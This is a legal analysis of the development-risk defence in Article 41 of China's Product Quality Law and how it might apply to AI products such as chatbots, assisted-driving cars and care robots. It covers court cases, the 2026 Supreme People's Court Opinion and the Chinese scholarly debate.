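# The development-risk defence in Article 41 of China's Product Quality Law and harm caused by AI

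## What does Article 41 excuse, and what must the producer prove?

Article 41 of China's Product Quality Law makes producers pay for the harm their defective products cause, with three exceptions. One is the development-risk defence (发展风险抗辩), under which a producer is not liable if it proves that science and technology could not reveal the defect when the product went onto the market. The law dates from 1993. Lawmakers last amended it in December 2018, and that version is in force, according to China Justice Observer's *Product Quality Law of China (2018)*, an entry in an English-language database of Chinese statutes.

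In a hypothetical case, a company sells pans with a new coating after running every test that chemists know of and finding no problem. Six years later, researchers discover that the coating gives off a compound that damages the liver, and by then several thousand people are ill. Neither the company nor its customers were careless. The loss falls either on the people who became ill or on the company, which spreads it across its insurers, shareholders and later buyers.

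Under fault liability, where a defendant pays only if it acted intentionally or failed to take proper care, the pan users would get nothing. Product liability exists largely to avoid that result. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide whose China chapter comes from the law firm King & Wood, describes the producer's liability as strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. The victim may sue either the producer or the seller, and the two settle the loss between themselves afterwards, but the seller ultimately bears it only if it was at fault. The development-risk defence is an exception to the producer's strict liability. When it succeeds, the pan users get nothing, just as they would under fault liability.

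### The rule and the burden of proof

The basic rule in Article 41 covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product itself. Since September 2024 buyers have also been able to claim for the product itself in the same tort suit, under a Supreme People's Court interpretation of the Civil Code. The producer then escapes liability if it can prove any one of three things, which the Beijing Lawyers Association's *律师办理产品质量责任纠纷案件业务操作指引* (2025), a handbook for lawyers in product cases, lists as follows:

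1. it did not put the product into circulation;
2. the defect that caused the harm did not yet exist when it put the product into circulation;
3. the level of science and technology at that time could not reveal that the defect existed.

The claimant must first prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them. Courts do not apply this requirement very strictly to consumers. According to Chambers, if a claimant offers prima facie evidence of a possible defect and of damage, the court will often require the manufacturer or seller to prove that the product was not defective. A high likelihood of causation is usually enough.

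The producer bears the burden of proving any of the three defences from the start. Development risk is hard to prove because the producer must show that no method then available would have exposed the defect. If the experts disagree and the judge remains unsure, the producer loses.

Much of the relevant evidence (test logs, early complaints, internal memos about odd results) is in the producer's files. Chinese civil procedure imposes no general duty to hand over documents, but a claimant can ask the court to obtain an inspection report that the producer holds. The court may also draw an adverse conclusion when a party withholds evidence without good reason. A producer that pleads ignorance and then refuses to open its records therefore takes a considerable risk.

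### Taking the defence apart

The development-risk defence presupposes a defect. It matters only once the court accepts that the product was unreasonably dangerous and that the danger already existed when the product left the producer. A producer that argues its product was safe is denying the claim, and if it wins on that point, it needs no defence.

On the wording of Article 41, knowledge is judged at the date when the particular item that did the harm was put into circulation, not when it was designed or when the accident happened. This has an odd consequence for a product that stays on sale for years: a pan that left the factory a month before the first paper on liver damage may fall within the defence, while an identical pan that left the same line a year later does not.

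It is less clear whose knowledge counts. The English summary in Chambers refers to standards that "did not enable the manufacturer to detect the defect", which might suggest that the manufacturer's own abilities matter. The Chinese text refers only to the level of science and technology (科学技术水平), which Chinese commentators generally take to mean the level reached by society as a whole. There are good reasons for this reading. If the producer's own knowledge were the test, a firm with a poor laboratory would be better protected than a firm with a good one. Industry practice would be a somewhat better test, but the defence would then reward a whole industry for neglecting a line of research.

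"Society as a whole" could mean China or the world. A court that looked only at Chinese research would excuse a producer for a danger that a foreign journal had already described. The wording sets no national limit, which supports the wider reading, particularly for companies that sell abroad and read the foreign literature anyway. The text does not settle the harder case of a finding that nobody had published, or that only a handful of specialists could have come across.

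The phrase "could not reveal" concerns whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be prevented. A company that knew its coating was toxic but had no way to make it safe cannot use the defence. Expense does not obviously help either, because if a test existed but was very expensive, the defect could have been found and the producer chose not to look. A harder case arises when everyone knows that one battery in a million will catch fire but no test can identify which one. Article 41 refers to the existence of "the defect", which a lawyer could read as either the known general danger or the undetectable defect in the individual battery. But a producer that knows the failure rate can at least price the risk, insure against it and warn about it, which makes the case for excusing the producer much weaker.

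### Later defects and safety standards

The later-defect defence, number two in the list above, is easy to confuse with development risk because both depend on the date the product entered circulation. The later-defect defence covers a product that left the factory sound and was then damaged by a carrier, a repairer or the user. Development risk covers a flaw that was there all along but that nobody had the knowledge to detect. A producer would have trouble proving both defences for the same flaw.

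Compliance with a safety standard is a separate issue, which falls under the definition of a defect in Article 46. A product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Where a national or industry standard protects health and safety, a product that fails the standard is also defective. A product that meets the standard can still be defective. According to Chambers, courts also ask whether a compliant product meets a reasonable person's expectations of safety.

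A producer whose product breached an existing standard will struggle to invoke the development-risk defence, because a standard against a hazard is good evidence that people knew of the hazard and could test for it. If the product met every standard but turned out to be dangerous, the producer is in a better position, but compliance alone does not prove the defence. Standards lag behind research, and the defence under Article 41 depends on what science could reveal, whether or not a standards committee had acted on it.

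In practice, compliance with standards often ends the dispute before anyone reaches the defences. The Beijing Lawyers Association reports a case from Sichuan in which a man died when his tracked combine harvester hit a rock on sloping ground, overturned and threw him out. His family sued the manufacturer and the dealer because the machine had no seat belt. They lost at first instance and again on appeal in 2023. The courts found that the machine met the national standard for harvesters, which did not require a seat belt on that type, and that the family had not shown a defect. The development-risk defence played no part in the case and could hardly have applied, because the lack of a seat belt was obvious.

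In a Huaihua case on automatic emergency braking, the court found a car defective because the braking system fell short of the marketing claims, despite a disclaimer in the manual. In a similar case in Taizhou, an appeal court found no defect where the manual had clearly warned that the system could not detect certain targets. Chambers concludes from these cases that, where no safety standard applies, courts may judge reasonable expectations partly by the state of technological development. A producer can therefore use the limits of technology to argue that its product was not defective, and a well-advised producer will try this before relying on a defence it has to prove.

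### What the Civil Code adds

The three defences in Article 41 still apply under China's Civil Code, which has been in force since January 2021. Article 1202 of the Code states the producer's basic liability without repeating the defences. But under Article 1178, where the Code or another law provides that a person is not liable, or is liable for less, that provision applies, and this includes Article 41.

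Under Article 1206, when a defect is discovered after a product has entered circulation, the producer and the seller must act promptly by stopping sales, warning users or recalling the product. If they act late or inadequately and the harm grows, they are liable for the additional harm. If they recall the product, they must pay the necessary costs that affected people incur as a result. Chinese scholars connect this article with a follow-up observation duty (跟踪观察义务), under which a producer must watch for dangers after sale and respond when they appear. Without some duty to watch, a producer could delay its obligations by not reading complaints.

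Suppose the pan company proves that nobody could have discovered the liver damage before March 2026, when the first study appears. A customer who fell ill in 2024 from a pan bought in 2021 recovers nothing under Article 41. Suppose also that the company learns of the study in March but warns nobody until December. If a customer keeps cooking with the pan through the summer and their condition worsens, they can claim for the worsening under Article 1206. The defence does not cover this claim, because the company failed to act after the defect was known. If that failure leads to death or serious damage to health, Article 1207 also allows punitive damages.

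The Code also lets a person endangered by a defect demand that the producer remove the danger before any injury occurs. Article 41 excuses the producer from paying compensation, so there is a good argument that the defence does not affect this claim either. A successful defence therefore removes compensation for harm that happened while nobody could have known about the defect. How much that matters depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent and how much of the damage has already been done by then.

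### Origin and use in court

The 1993 law already contained the three defences in Article 29, which the 2000 amendment renumbered as Article 41. They were modelled on the European Community's 1985 Directive on product liability, and the Chinese development-risk clause closely follows the Directive's wording.

Chinese producers seem to rely on the defence very little. Chambers reports that defendants generally contest the existence of a defect and the causal link, and none of the recent decisions it singles out as significant was decided on development risk. It gives no success rate, so this is an inference from what lawyers choose to argue, and it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a well-prepared plea. Producers probably avoid the defence because they would bear the whole burden of proof on that point and come close to conceding that the product was dangerous. If they deny the defect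 instead, part of the burden stays with the claimant.

### The 2023 draft revision

On 18 October 2023 China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), published a complete redraft of the Product Quality Law and invited comments for one month (SAMR, *关于征求《中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）》意见的通知*, 2023). The draft, *中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）*, repeats the producer's liability and all three defences in Article 72, including the development-risk defence, and still requires the producer to prove them. The main change is a qualification that the defences apply unless the law provides otherwise. This would allow a separate statute, on medicines or AI for instance, to withdraw the development-risk defence for one class of products.

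The draft would also change other rules that affect the defence. Article 108 would define a defect as an unreasonable danger and drop the reference to standards, although Article 12 would still require producers to meet mandatory ones. Under Article 80, claims would expire twenty years after delivery to the first consumer, instead of the present ten. Hidden dangers often take a long time to emerge, so the longer period would probably bring more cases in which the defence matters. Articles 17 and 74 would keep the recall duty and the liability for harm that grows after a defect is discovered.

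The draft defines a product as an item (物品) that someone has processed or made for sale. The present law's definition is almost the same, but it describes a product as a "product" (产品) rather than an "item". If anything, the new word suggests physical things, and the draft does not mention software. It therefore does little to clarify when an AI system is a product. The Supreme People's Court's Opinion of September 2026 on AI disputes is now relevant to that question.

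The revision has since stalled. In September 2023 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, placed it in the top category of its five-year plan, for bills it expected to consider before its term ends in 2028. NPC Observer (2023) notes in its translation that such plans are not binding. The State Council, which is supposed to submit the bill, then left it out of its 2025 programme. SESEC's *China State Council 2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites unnamed insiders at SAMR who thought the draft was not yet mature and needed more work on feasibility. SESEC considered a new round of revision unlikely in the short term.

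The Product Quality Law is on none of the lists in the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), as amended in April. The plan names 15 bills for continued review, 19 for a first reading, and a longer list of preparatory projects that includes legislation on the healthy development of AI. The law is also not among the revisions that SESEC's *SAMR Releases 2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) highlights from SAMR's own agenda, which concern certification bodies, testing institutions and barcodes. Road traffic law is moving faster. In August, lawmakers took up a draft revision with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. In product liability cases, courts in late 2026 still apply the 2018 text, whose development-risk defence has not changed in substance since 1993.

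## Which AI harms can the defence reach?

The development-risk defence matters only where product liability applies. If a court treats an AI system as a service, the claimant must prove fault, and the provider does not need Article 41. So far Chinese courts have treated a chatbot as a service and cars as products, so the defence mainly concerns AI built into physical objects.

### The Hangzhou chatbot case

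The leading decision comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) report in the China chapter of the Chambers guide that the court published it as a typical case on 29 December 2025. Song and Wu (2026) give the facts in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*. In June 2025 a user identified only as Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. Liang objected, but the app kept generating replies that the campus existed, and it generated a promise of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When Liang pasted in the university's own admissions page, the app generated a reply that admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

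The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, and the company had not used the model to convey its own intentions or shown that it was willing to be bound by the output. A user also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

The court then refused to apply product liability, for four reasons:

- The app had no specific purpose, and no workable quality test existed for it.
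- The information it generated was not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control that information.
- Strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The claim therefore depended on fault. Liang sought compensation for a lost chance to apply and for the cost of checking the facts and suing. Because these are purely economic losses, the court looked for a breach of a duty of care. It said a provider has three such duties: to strictly screen out illegal content, to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and to take the measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no proof of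 loss and no causal link, and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

The court's third reason is close to what a producer would argue under Article 41. But in the Hangzhou case, unpredictability was one of the court's reasons for not applying strict liability at all, and the company never had to meet the burden of proof that Article 41 puts on producers. The court also applied a standard of care that was easier to satisfy, comparing the company with its industry rather than with the best scientific knowledge of the time.

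If the court had applied product liability, Article 41 would probably not have helped the company. People in the field knew in 2025 that chatbots produce false statements, and the company's notices warned of it. Classing the chatbot as a service therefore protected the company better than the defence could have.

The judgment is a limited guide because Liang, who proved neither loss nor causation, would have lost under product liability too, and because other Chinese courts are free to disagree. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, defended the approach in a comment published with Song and Wu's report, arguing that no output can be fully reproduced and that strict liability could have a chilling effect. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, praised the judgment in the same place but noted that scholars disagree sharply about the basis of liability.

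### Fault as the default in the 2026 Opinion

The Supreme People's Court took a similar position on 7 September 2026 in *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), hereafter the 2026 Opinion. Under point 3, liability for harm done with AI depends on fault unless a statute clearly provides for no-fault liability or presumes fault. According to *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (People's Daily, 2026), the aim is to avoid imposing too much liability on the industry in its early stage.

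Point 3 also lists factors for judges to weigh when they assess fault. These include the setting in which the AI is used, its autonomy and transparency, the risks it poses, how far users could foresee and control the harm, what developers and providers did to prevent it, and what was technically possible. The limits of technology therefore matter in a fault case as well, but as one factor among several.

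Point 7 covers generative AI services whose output damages someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The provider is liable if the victim sends it a notice with identification and preliminary evidence and it fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the output. A user who maliciously prompts the system into producing the content is also liable. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (Jiang Peishan, 2026), published in the court system's newspaper, explains that the drafters borrowed the notice requirement from the rules for internet platforms. Jiang adds that the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee would not rule out liability without notice where a provider ignores an obvious infringement. Jiang also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

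Point 7 does not deal with a chatbot whose bad advice leads to physical injury, so such a case would come under the general rule in point 3. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, reads the Opinion this way even for high-risk medical and financial applications. Sun, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, expects courts to demand more care from those providers but still to require fault. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot would then have to show what the provider should have done differently.

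### AI products

The Opinion treats AI products separately. Sun describes them as AI with a physical carrier, such as a self-driving car, that directly affects the safety of people and property. Product liability applies to them. A court decides whether one is defective by weighing factors including the product's nature and use, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it.

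These factors leave judges considerable discretion. If users can hardly intervene, the product's safety depends more on its design, so a dangerous failure should be easier to call a defect. The ability to learn is harder to assess. It might show that the maker released a product it could not keep within safe limits, or support the argument that the danger arose only after release.

Neither Sun's account nor the Supreme People's Court's summary of the Opinion mentions Article 41 or undiscoverable defects. Jiang describes how the drafters left some questions open, naming copyright in AI output and the use of training data but not development risk. The defence is still available because Point 3 directs courts to apply the Product Quality Law, which includes Article 41. The Opinion is a guidance document, not a formal judicial interpretation, and could not repeal a statutory defence.

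Talking toys are hard to classify as either products or services. 央视新闻's *AI回答得太快 居然也是个“bug” 让玩具“想一下再回答* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, describes plush toys from Dongguan that talk with children. If the battery burns a child, product liability clearly applies. If the toy tells a child to climb out of a window, the parents will argue that it is a physical product with a dangerous function, and the maker will compare it to the Hangzhou chatbot. The parents have the better argument, since the maker sold the toy to small children for one particular use. But Sun distinguishes AI products from services that put out information by whether they have a physical carrier, and the toy has a physical carrier and also puts out information.

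### Cars

The defence is most likely to come up in cases involving cars. Liu Xi (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that, under the Opinion, the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law govern compensation for crashes that involve automated or assisted driving. If a defect in the vehicle caused the crash, the victim can also bring a product liability claim against the maker or the seller.

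A person using assisted driving is still the driver and must watch the road. A crash may result from both a defect and the driver's carelessness, and the victim can claim against both the driver and the maker or seller. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), bases the division of liability on Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each party pays according to its responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot tell how much each contributed.

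A carmaker in such a case cannot win simply by showing that it took reasonable care. It can deny that the car was defective, blame the driver for part or all of the crash, or plead development risk. The Opinion makes that last plea riskier, because a court that needs complete records of the driving system's operation to establish the cause may order the carmaker to hand them over, and those records may also show earlier near misses of the same kind.

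The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the Standing Committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026, covers a different kind of responsibility, that for traffic violations. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the authorities would deal with the maker or importer instead of a driver. Cui Shuang (2026), in *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么*, adds that a company claiming the function was unrelated to the violation would have to prove it. The draft treats a car as an ordinary car if it has only assisted driving or if its automated driving function is switched off.

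The rule on violations determines who is responsible when a car runs a red light, but it does not determine who compensates a person the car hits. A maker could be held responsible for the violation and still plead Article 41 against the victim's claim, although the violation would be useful evidence that the car was defective. The rule also would not cover most cars with driving software. Cui puts the share of passenger cars with combined driver assistance at 70.5 per cent.

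### Known failures and unpredicted mistakes

If Article 41 covers an AI product, the wording of the defence is harder to apply to it than to a coated pan. Engineers have long known that vision models, which identify objects in camera images, sometimes misread unusual scenes, but they often cannot predict which scene will cause the next mistake. Whether the defence succeeds therefore depends on how the court describes "the defect", as it does with the one battery in a million that catches fire.

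A court could describe the defect broadly, as a tendency to misread unusual scenes. That tendency was well known, so the defence would fail for practically every product that relies on machine learning. The court could instead describe the defect narrowly, as a failure to recognise one particular lorry, at one angle, in one kind of light. Hardly anyone could have predicted that failure, and the defence would succeed so often that little would remain of strict liability.

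The defect is better described as the general weakness that made the product unreasonably dangerous. If the claimant proves that a car fails to brake for stationary vehicles at dusk, the maker should have to show that no test then available could have revealed that weakness. Showing that nobody had tested the car with the particular lorry and road in the accident would not be enough. The Huaihua decision on automatic braking fits this approach because the court assessed what the braking system could do in general.

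Even so, a court would have to decide how extensive a search "could reveal" covers. Given unlimited time, a maker with a good simulator could find almost any failure, so the defence would almost never apply if the phrase included a search of that kind. A workable test would be whether a known method would have led a competent tester to the weakness, even at considerable expense. The defence would still be available where researchers had not yet recognised a whole type of failure and so had no reason to look for it.

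### Behaviour learned after sale

Suppose a home-care robot lifts people slowly when it leaves the factory, learns over several months that its owner prefers to be lifted quickly, and eventually drops her. The maker will raise the later-defect defence, arguing that the robot was safe when sold and that the dangerous behaviour came later.

The owner will reply that the defect was there from the start, because the maker sold a robot that could learn to lift at an unsafe speed. This is the stronger argument where the maker designed the learning process and could have limited it. Unlike an ordinary machine damaged by an outside repairer, the robot changed in a way its maker designed it to.

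If the court agrees with the owner, the maker can still raise the development-risk defence and try to prove that nobody at the time of sale could have discovered that the robot would learn this behaviour. The court would again have to distinguish known failures from unpredicted ones, which is difficult because engineers know in general that a system rewarded for speed may sacrifice safety. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a 2024 article on reforming AI product liability, argues that courts applying the later-defect defence need to account for self-learning and updates.

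Some AI products learn only through updates from their maker. A carmaker, for example, may collect data from its fleet, retrain the model centrally and send the new version to every car. The maker itself has then changed the product, so the legal difficulty concerns updates.

### Updates after sale

It is fairly easy to determine when a pan was put into circulation, because it leaves the factory once. The Dongguan toymaker that CCTV News (央视新闻) visited updates its AI toys every month, including toys already sold abroad. It is unclear whether an update puts a toy into circulation again.

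If every update counts, the date moves forward each month, and a maker that still supports its product can rarely rely on the defect having been undetectable at the original sale. This would protect users, but it would also give makers a reason to stop updating, because a firm that abandoned its toys after the sale would keep the original date.

If no update counts as putting the product into circulation again, a maker could replace all the software in a five-year-old car and a court would still judge the new software by what was known five years earlier. That is hard to justify when the maker wrote the dangerous code last month.

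A court could avoid both results by treating an update as new circulation only for the parts it changes. A new vision model would get a new circulation date, while a new map or a cosmetic change to the screen would leave the old date for everything else. The statute gives some support for distinguishing between updates, because it defines a product as something made for sale. A toy owner who buys an extra voice for 19.9 yuan, as one Shenzhen platform allows, has bought something new. A free monthly update is harder to fit into that definition, although the original price may cover it.

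### A worked example

A woman buys a new car with assisted driving in March 2027. It meets the mandatory national safety standard for such systems, which takes effect that January. In November 2027 researchers publish a paper showing that the type of vision model the car uses can mistake striped reflective panels for road markings at dusk. The maker sends out a software update in January 2028 that doesn't fix the flaw. In June 2028 the car drives into a stationary maintenance lorry with striped panels. The owner has no time to take over and is seriously injured.

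This example assumes that the flaw makes the car defective, that it was present in March 2027 and that no method could have revealed it before the paper. A court that described the defect broadly would reject the defence, whatever date it used to judge the state of knowledge. If the court accepted the narrower description, the result would depend on that date.

| Date the court uses | State of knowledge | Result under Article 41 |
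|---|---|---|
| March 2027, when the maker put the car into circulation | No method could reveal the flaw | The defence succeeds |
| January 2028, if every update is a new circulation | The paper had been public for two months | The defence fails |
| The last change to the vision model | If the update replaced the model, the paper was public; if it changed only other software, the March 2027 date stands | The defence fails if the update replaced the model and succeeds if it did not |
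| June 2028, when the crash happened | The paper had been public for seven months | The defence would fail, but the wording of Article 41 excludes this date |

March 2027 is the most natural date under the present wording, particularly if the update did not change the vision model. The owner would then recover nothing from the maker under Article 41. Compulsory traffic insurance would not pay her either, because it does not cover people inside the insured car.

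She may still have a claim under Article 1206 of the Civil Code for harm that a late or inadequate response added. The January update shows that the maker could reach every car. If it knew of the paper by then, it could have warned drivers or switched off the function at dusk until it had a repair. The better view is that she can claim for all the harm from the crash, because a timely response could have prevented it. The maker might argue that its response added nothing to an earlier injury, since she was unhurt until June.

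She would have to show that the maker's response was late or inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the crash. If the maker says it never saw the paper, the case depends on how closely it had to follow research after the sale. Internal messages and the contents of the January update would be important evidence.

The choice of date matters most if the maker behaved well. Suppose it read the paper in November, warned every owner within days and worked as fast as it could on a repair that was still unfinished in June. The owner would probably have no claim under Article 1206. But if the January update counted as a new circulation, the maker would be strictly liable, because the defect was discoverable by then. If the crash had happened in October 2027, before both the paper and the update, the owner would have had no claim against the maker under either article.

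## Should the defence protect AI makers? The Chinese debate

Chinese scholars have debated since at least 2020 whether people injured by undiscoverable flaws in AI should go without compensation. The three papers that deal most directly with the defence would all keep it, but one defines it so strictly that AI makers could rarely use it. None of the Chinese authors discussed here calls for abolishing it outright for AI, although some of their arguments lead in that direction.

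### Keeping the defence

The clearest support for the defence comes from Hu Yuancong of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. In the abstract of *人工智能产品发展风险抗辩制度的理论冲突与平衡协调* (2020), Hu calls a development-risk defence for AI products imperative. Article 41 already applied to AI products in 2020, so Hu presumably wants a defence redesigned for AI, which could be wider or narrower than the present one.

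The abstract names six conflicts that such a defence would have to balance, but doesn't work through them. One is between the benefits and harms that a product brings to people who never bought it. A self-driving car, for example, may prevent some collisions with pedestrians but cause others. Cost conflicts with return because longer testing delays sales. Safety conflicts with usefulness because the surest way to keep a care robot from dropping people is to stop it from lifting them. Hu also sets rights against economic benefit, fairness against efficiency, and incentive against restraint, since Hu wants to encourage the industry while checking the tendency of AI products to harm the people they serve.

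The abstract gives these aims but no specific limits on the defence, such as a list of excluded products. It also links the defence to AI's status as a strategic industry, which is a weak reason for denying compensation. If the whole country gains from AI, the state can subsidise research out of taxes rather than through a defence that leaves injured people to bear the cost. Research grants wouldn't ease a firm's fear of unlimited claims, but a cap on compensation would, and victims would still receive something.

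In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2021) of Zhengzhou University would also keep the defence for the sake of innovation. Because a separate firm often designs the AI, they would make designers strictly liable alongside producers, with the same three defences. But they warn that a designer would find development risk hard to prove, because it would be liable for any design risk that existing technology can identify or estimate in advance, even if nobody can avoid that risk. Designers can predict at the design stage that a system that learns will make decisions people cannot know beforehand, so Ning and Li conclude that self-learning is no excuse. They give the example of a self-driving car that learns to drift and causes an accident while parking that way. They treat this as a design flaw because the designer should not have let the car learn the manoeuvre.

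This describes "the defect" broadly, and on that description the defence fails for almost every product that learns. Ning and Li themselves accept that some design defects in AI become fully clear only in use, so they want recall rules for AI products. Their concession supports asking whether anyone could have discovered the particular weakness.

Their proposal on the burden of proof would make the defence matter more. A victim would only have to show, from the way the AI behaved, that its design caused the harm. The designer would then have to prove that the design was not defective. Makers would gain less by simply denying the defect, so more of them would probably use the development-risk defence.

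The two authors illustrate their idea of a defect with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In their view, the car was defective if it failed to detect her or reacted too late, but not if a collision was already unavoidable when it detected her. Her family could hardly have known which of these happened without the car's records, so there is a strong case for making the company prove it.

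### Narrowing it

Zheng Zhifeng, also at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, would keep the defence but limit it. In the abstract of *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (法律科学, 2024), Zheng proposes distinguishing between AI products by level of risk and imposing a follow-up observation duty on producers.

The abstract does not specify the rule for each level of risk. The obvious design would deny the defence to makers of high-risk products, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, and keep it for other makers. This would protect people where an unknown flaw is likely to kill or maim. It would also be fairly predictable for makers, who would know before release whether they had the defence.

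Regulators assign a product to a risk level based on its known dangers, so the level does not account for the unknown dangers that the development-risk defence covers. A talking plush toy might count as low-risk until researchers discover that prolonged use harms small children in some unexpected way. Its maker would then have the defence because everyone had underestimated the danger. Risk levels would work better if lawmakers based them on the worst harm a product could do to a person, and better still if the defence never applied to death or serious injury.

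The follow-up observation duty could limit the defence in two ways, and it is unclear from the abstract which is meant. Under the milder version, a maker that fails to watch for dangers is liable for the additional harm caused by that failure. Article 1206 of the Civil Code already points to much the same result, so this version would mainly make the duty to watch explicit. Under the stricter version, the maker loses the defence altogether and is liable even to people injured before watching could have revealed the danger. This would give makers a strong incentive to watch, but it would also make them liable for harm that their failure to watch did not cause.

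A compromise would require the producer to prove both that it monitored for flaws and that proper monitoring would not have revealed this one in time to prevent the accident. In the worked example, the maker that missed the November 2027 paper would lose the defence for the June 2028 crash, but a maker that had read everything would still have it for a crash in October 2027, before the paper appeared. For products that makers can reach after sale, this rule would in effect move the date for judging knowledge from when the product entered circulation to shortly before the accident.

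Zheng sees no need for a separate defence for open-source AI. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, disagrees and would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage them, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. The dispute may matter little for product liability, because the Product Quality Law covers products made for sale and a model given away is arguably not one. A company that builds the free model into a robot and sells the robot is still a producer, and Wu's reason for the exemption does not apply to that company.

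### The case for removing it

One argument for removing the defence is that AI is opaque. Ning and Li observe that even specialists struggle to explain how a complex AI system reaches its decisions. This mainly supports shifting the burden of proof on defect to the maker, since the maker already has to prove development risk. But opacity also makes the defence easier to prove, because it is easier to show that no test could have revealed a flaw when a model is hard to inspect. A maker would therefore benefit from having chosen an opaque design. Lawmakers could address this without abolishing the defence by denying it to a maker that could have used a design that was easier to inspect.

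The maker's continuing control over its products is a better ground for liability. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, points out that AI makers can control products already on the market through central servers and networks, and can disable or repair them remotely. A carmaker can switch off a function in every car overnight, whereas a pan company has no control over a pan once it is sold. Huang is writing about criminal law and still excuses producers for defects that existing technology could not reveal. That conclusion does not automatically apply to compensation, because a criminal conviction requires blame and product liability does not. But control only helps once somebody has noticed the danger, so it justifies a demanding duty to act after sale more clearly than it justifies liability for the first, wholly unexpected accident.

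Zheng comes closest to removing the defence in a second 2024 article, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, on the liability of those who provide and use AI. Zheng would impose no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presume fault for limited-risk AI and require proof of fault for low-risk AI. The abstract justifies the no-fault rule as a way to compensate victims fully and spread the technology's risks fairly. It mentions no exception for undiscoverable defects. Without one, a company that both built and operated a self-driving taxi could escape liability as producer under Article 41 but still have to pay as provider.

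Wu rejects that approach, arguing that calling an activity high-risk does not justify strict liability. Wu would keep fault as the general rule and use evidence disclosure to help victims prove their case. Wu does not tie this argument to one country in the paper's abstract, but the proposed rule is close to the default that the Supreme People's Court adopted in the 2026 Opinion. The rule would also protect makers more than Article 41 does, because the victim would have to prove fault.

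Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han (2024), in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究*, similarly use the existing level of technology as a test of fault for generative AI, and assess that level by time and by industry. If "industry" means common practice, a provider that neglected research could escape liability because its competitors had neglected it too.

### Would liability for unknown dangers improve safety?

In *人工智能责任的法律与经济学*, which appeared in Chinese in 2024, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz frame the economic question as which liability rule keeps the cost of AI harm lowest. Defenders of Article 41 can argue that nobody can take precautions against a danger that nobody could discover, so liability would not change how the product is made and would only move the loss from the victim to the maker.

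But whether science can detect a flaw depends partly on how much makers spend on research. Suppose a robot maker expects its products to cause 100 million yuan of injuries through flaws that no existing test can find. Spending 20 million yuan on research would give it a 30 per cent chance of developing a test that finds the flaws before release. If the maker must pay for the injuries, the research saves it 30 million yuan on average and is worth doing as long as repairs are cheap. If the defence applies, the research saves it nothing in compensation, and the maker may even lose the defence because the new test would make the flaws detectable.

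If the programme's chance of success were below 20 per cent, it would not pay for itself even under full liability, so the rule would shift the loss without affecting research. Defenders of Article 41 are therefore right about dangers that research is unlikely to find, but wrong about those that remain unknown because nobody has had a reason to look.

Article 41 already limits a maker's incentive to avoid looking for defects, because ignorance is no defence if others could have found the defect. This works well for coated pans, which any university chemist can buy and test, but less well for AI. Few outsiders can examine a carmaker's vision model, its training data or the records from its fleet, so if the maker does not look for defects, probably nobody will. Courts that ask what a competent tester would have found could reduce the problem by assuming that the tester had full access to the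 system. The defence would still protect a maker that made no effort to invent better testing methods.

Liability can also affect how much a maker lets a product do. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model liability for products such as self-driving cars. They find that making AI liability for ordinary losses higher than the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when research and development suffer. A maker can respond without knowing of a particular flaw, for example by limiting the driving function to motorways or selling fewer robots in the first year. The finding suggests that a rule can discourage research and still benefit society, but it comes from a theoretical model that is not about Article 41 or undiscoverable defects and does not estimate the size of the effect in China.

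Jiang Yanbin and Gao Huiyi (2024), in *AI产品侵权归责原则的法经济学考察*, conclude that the driver bears the whole loss if the maker has taken due care. This gives drivers a reason to think about when to use automated functions. It makes less sense for an undiscoverable flaw, which the driver has even less chance of finding than the maker does.

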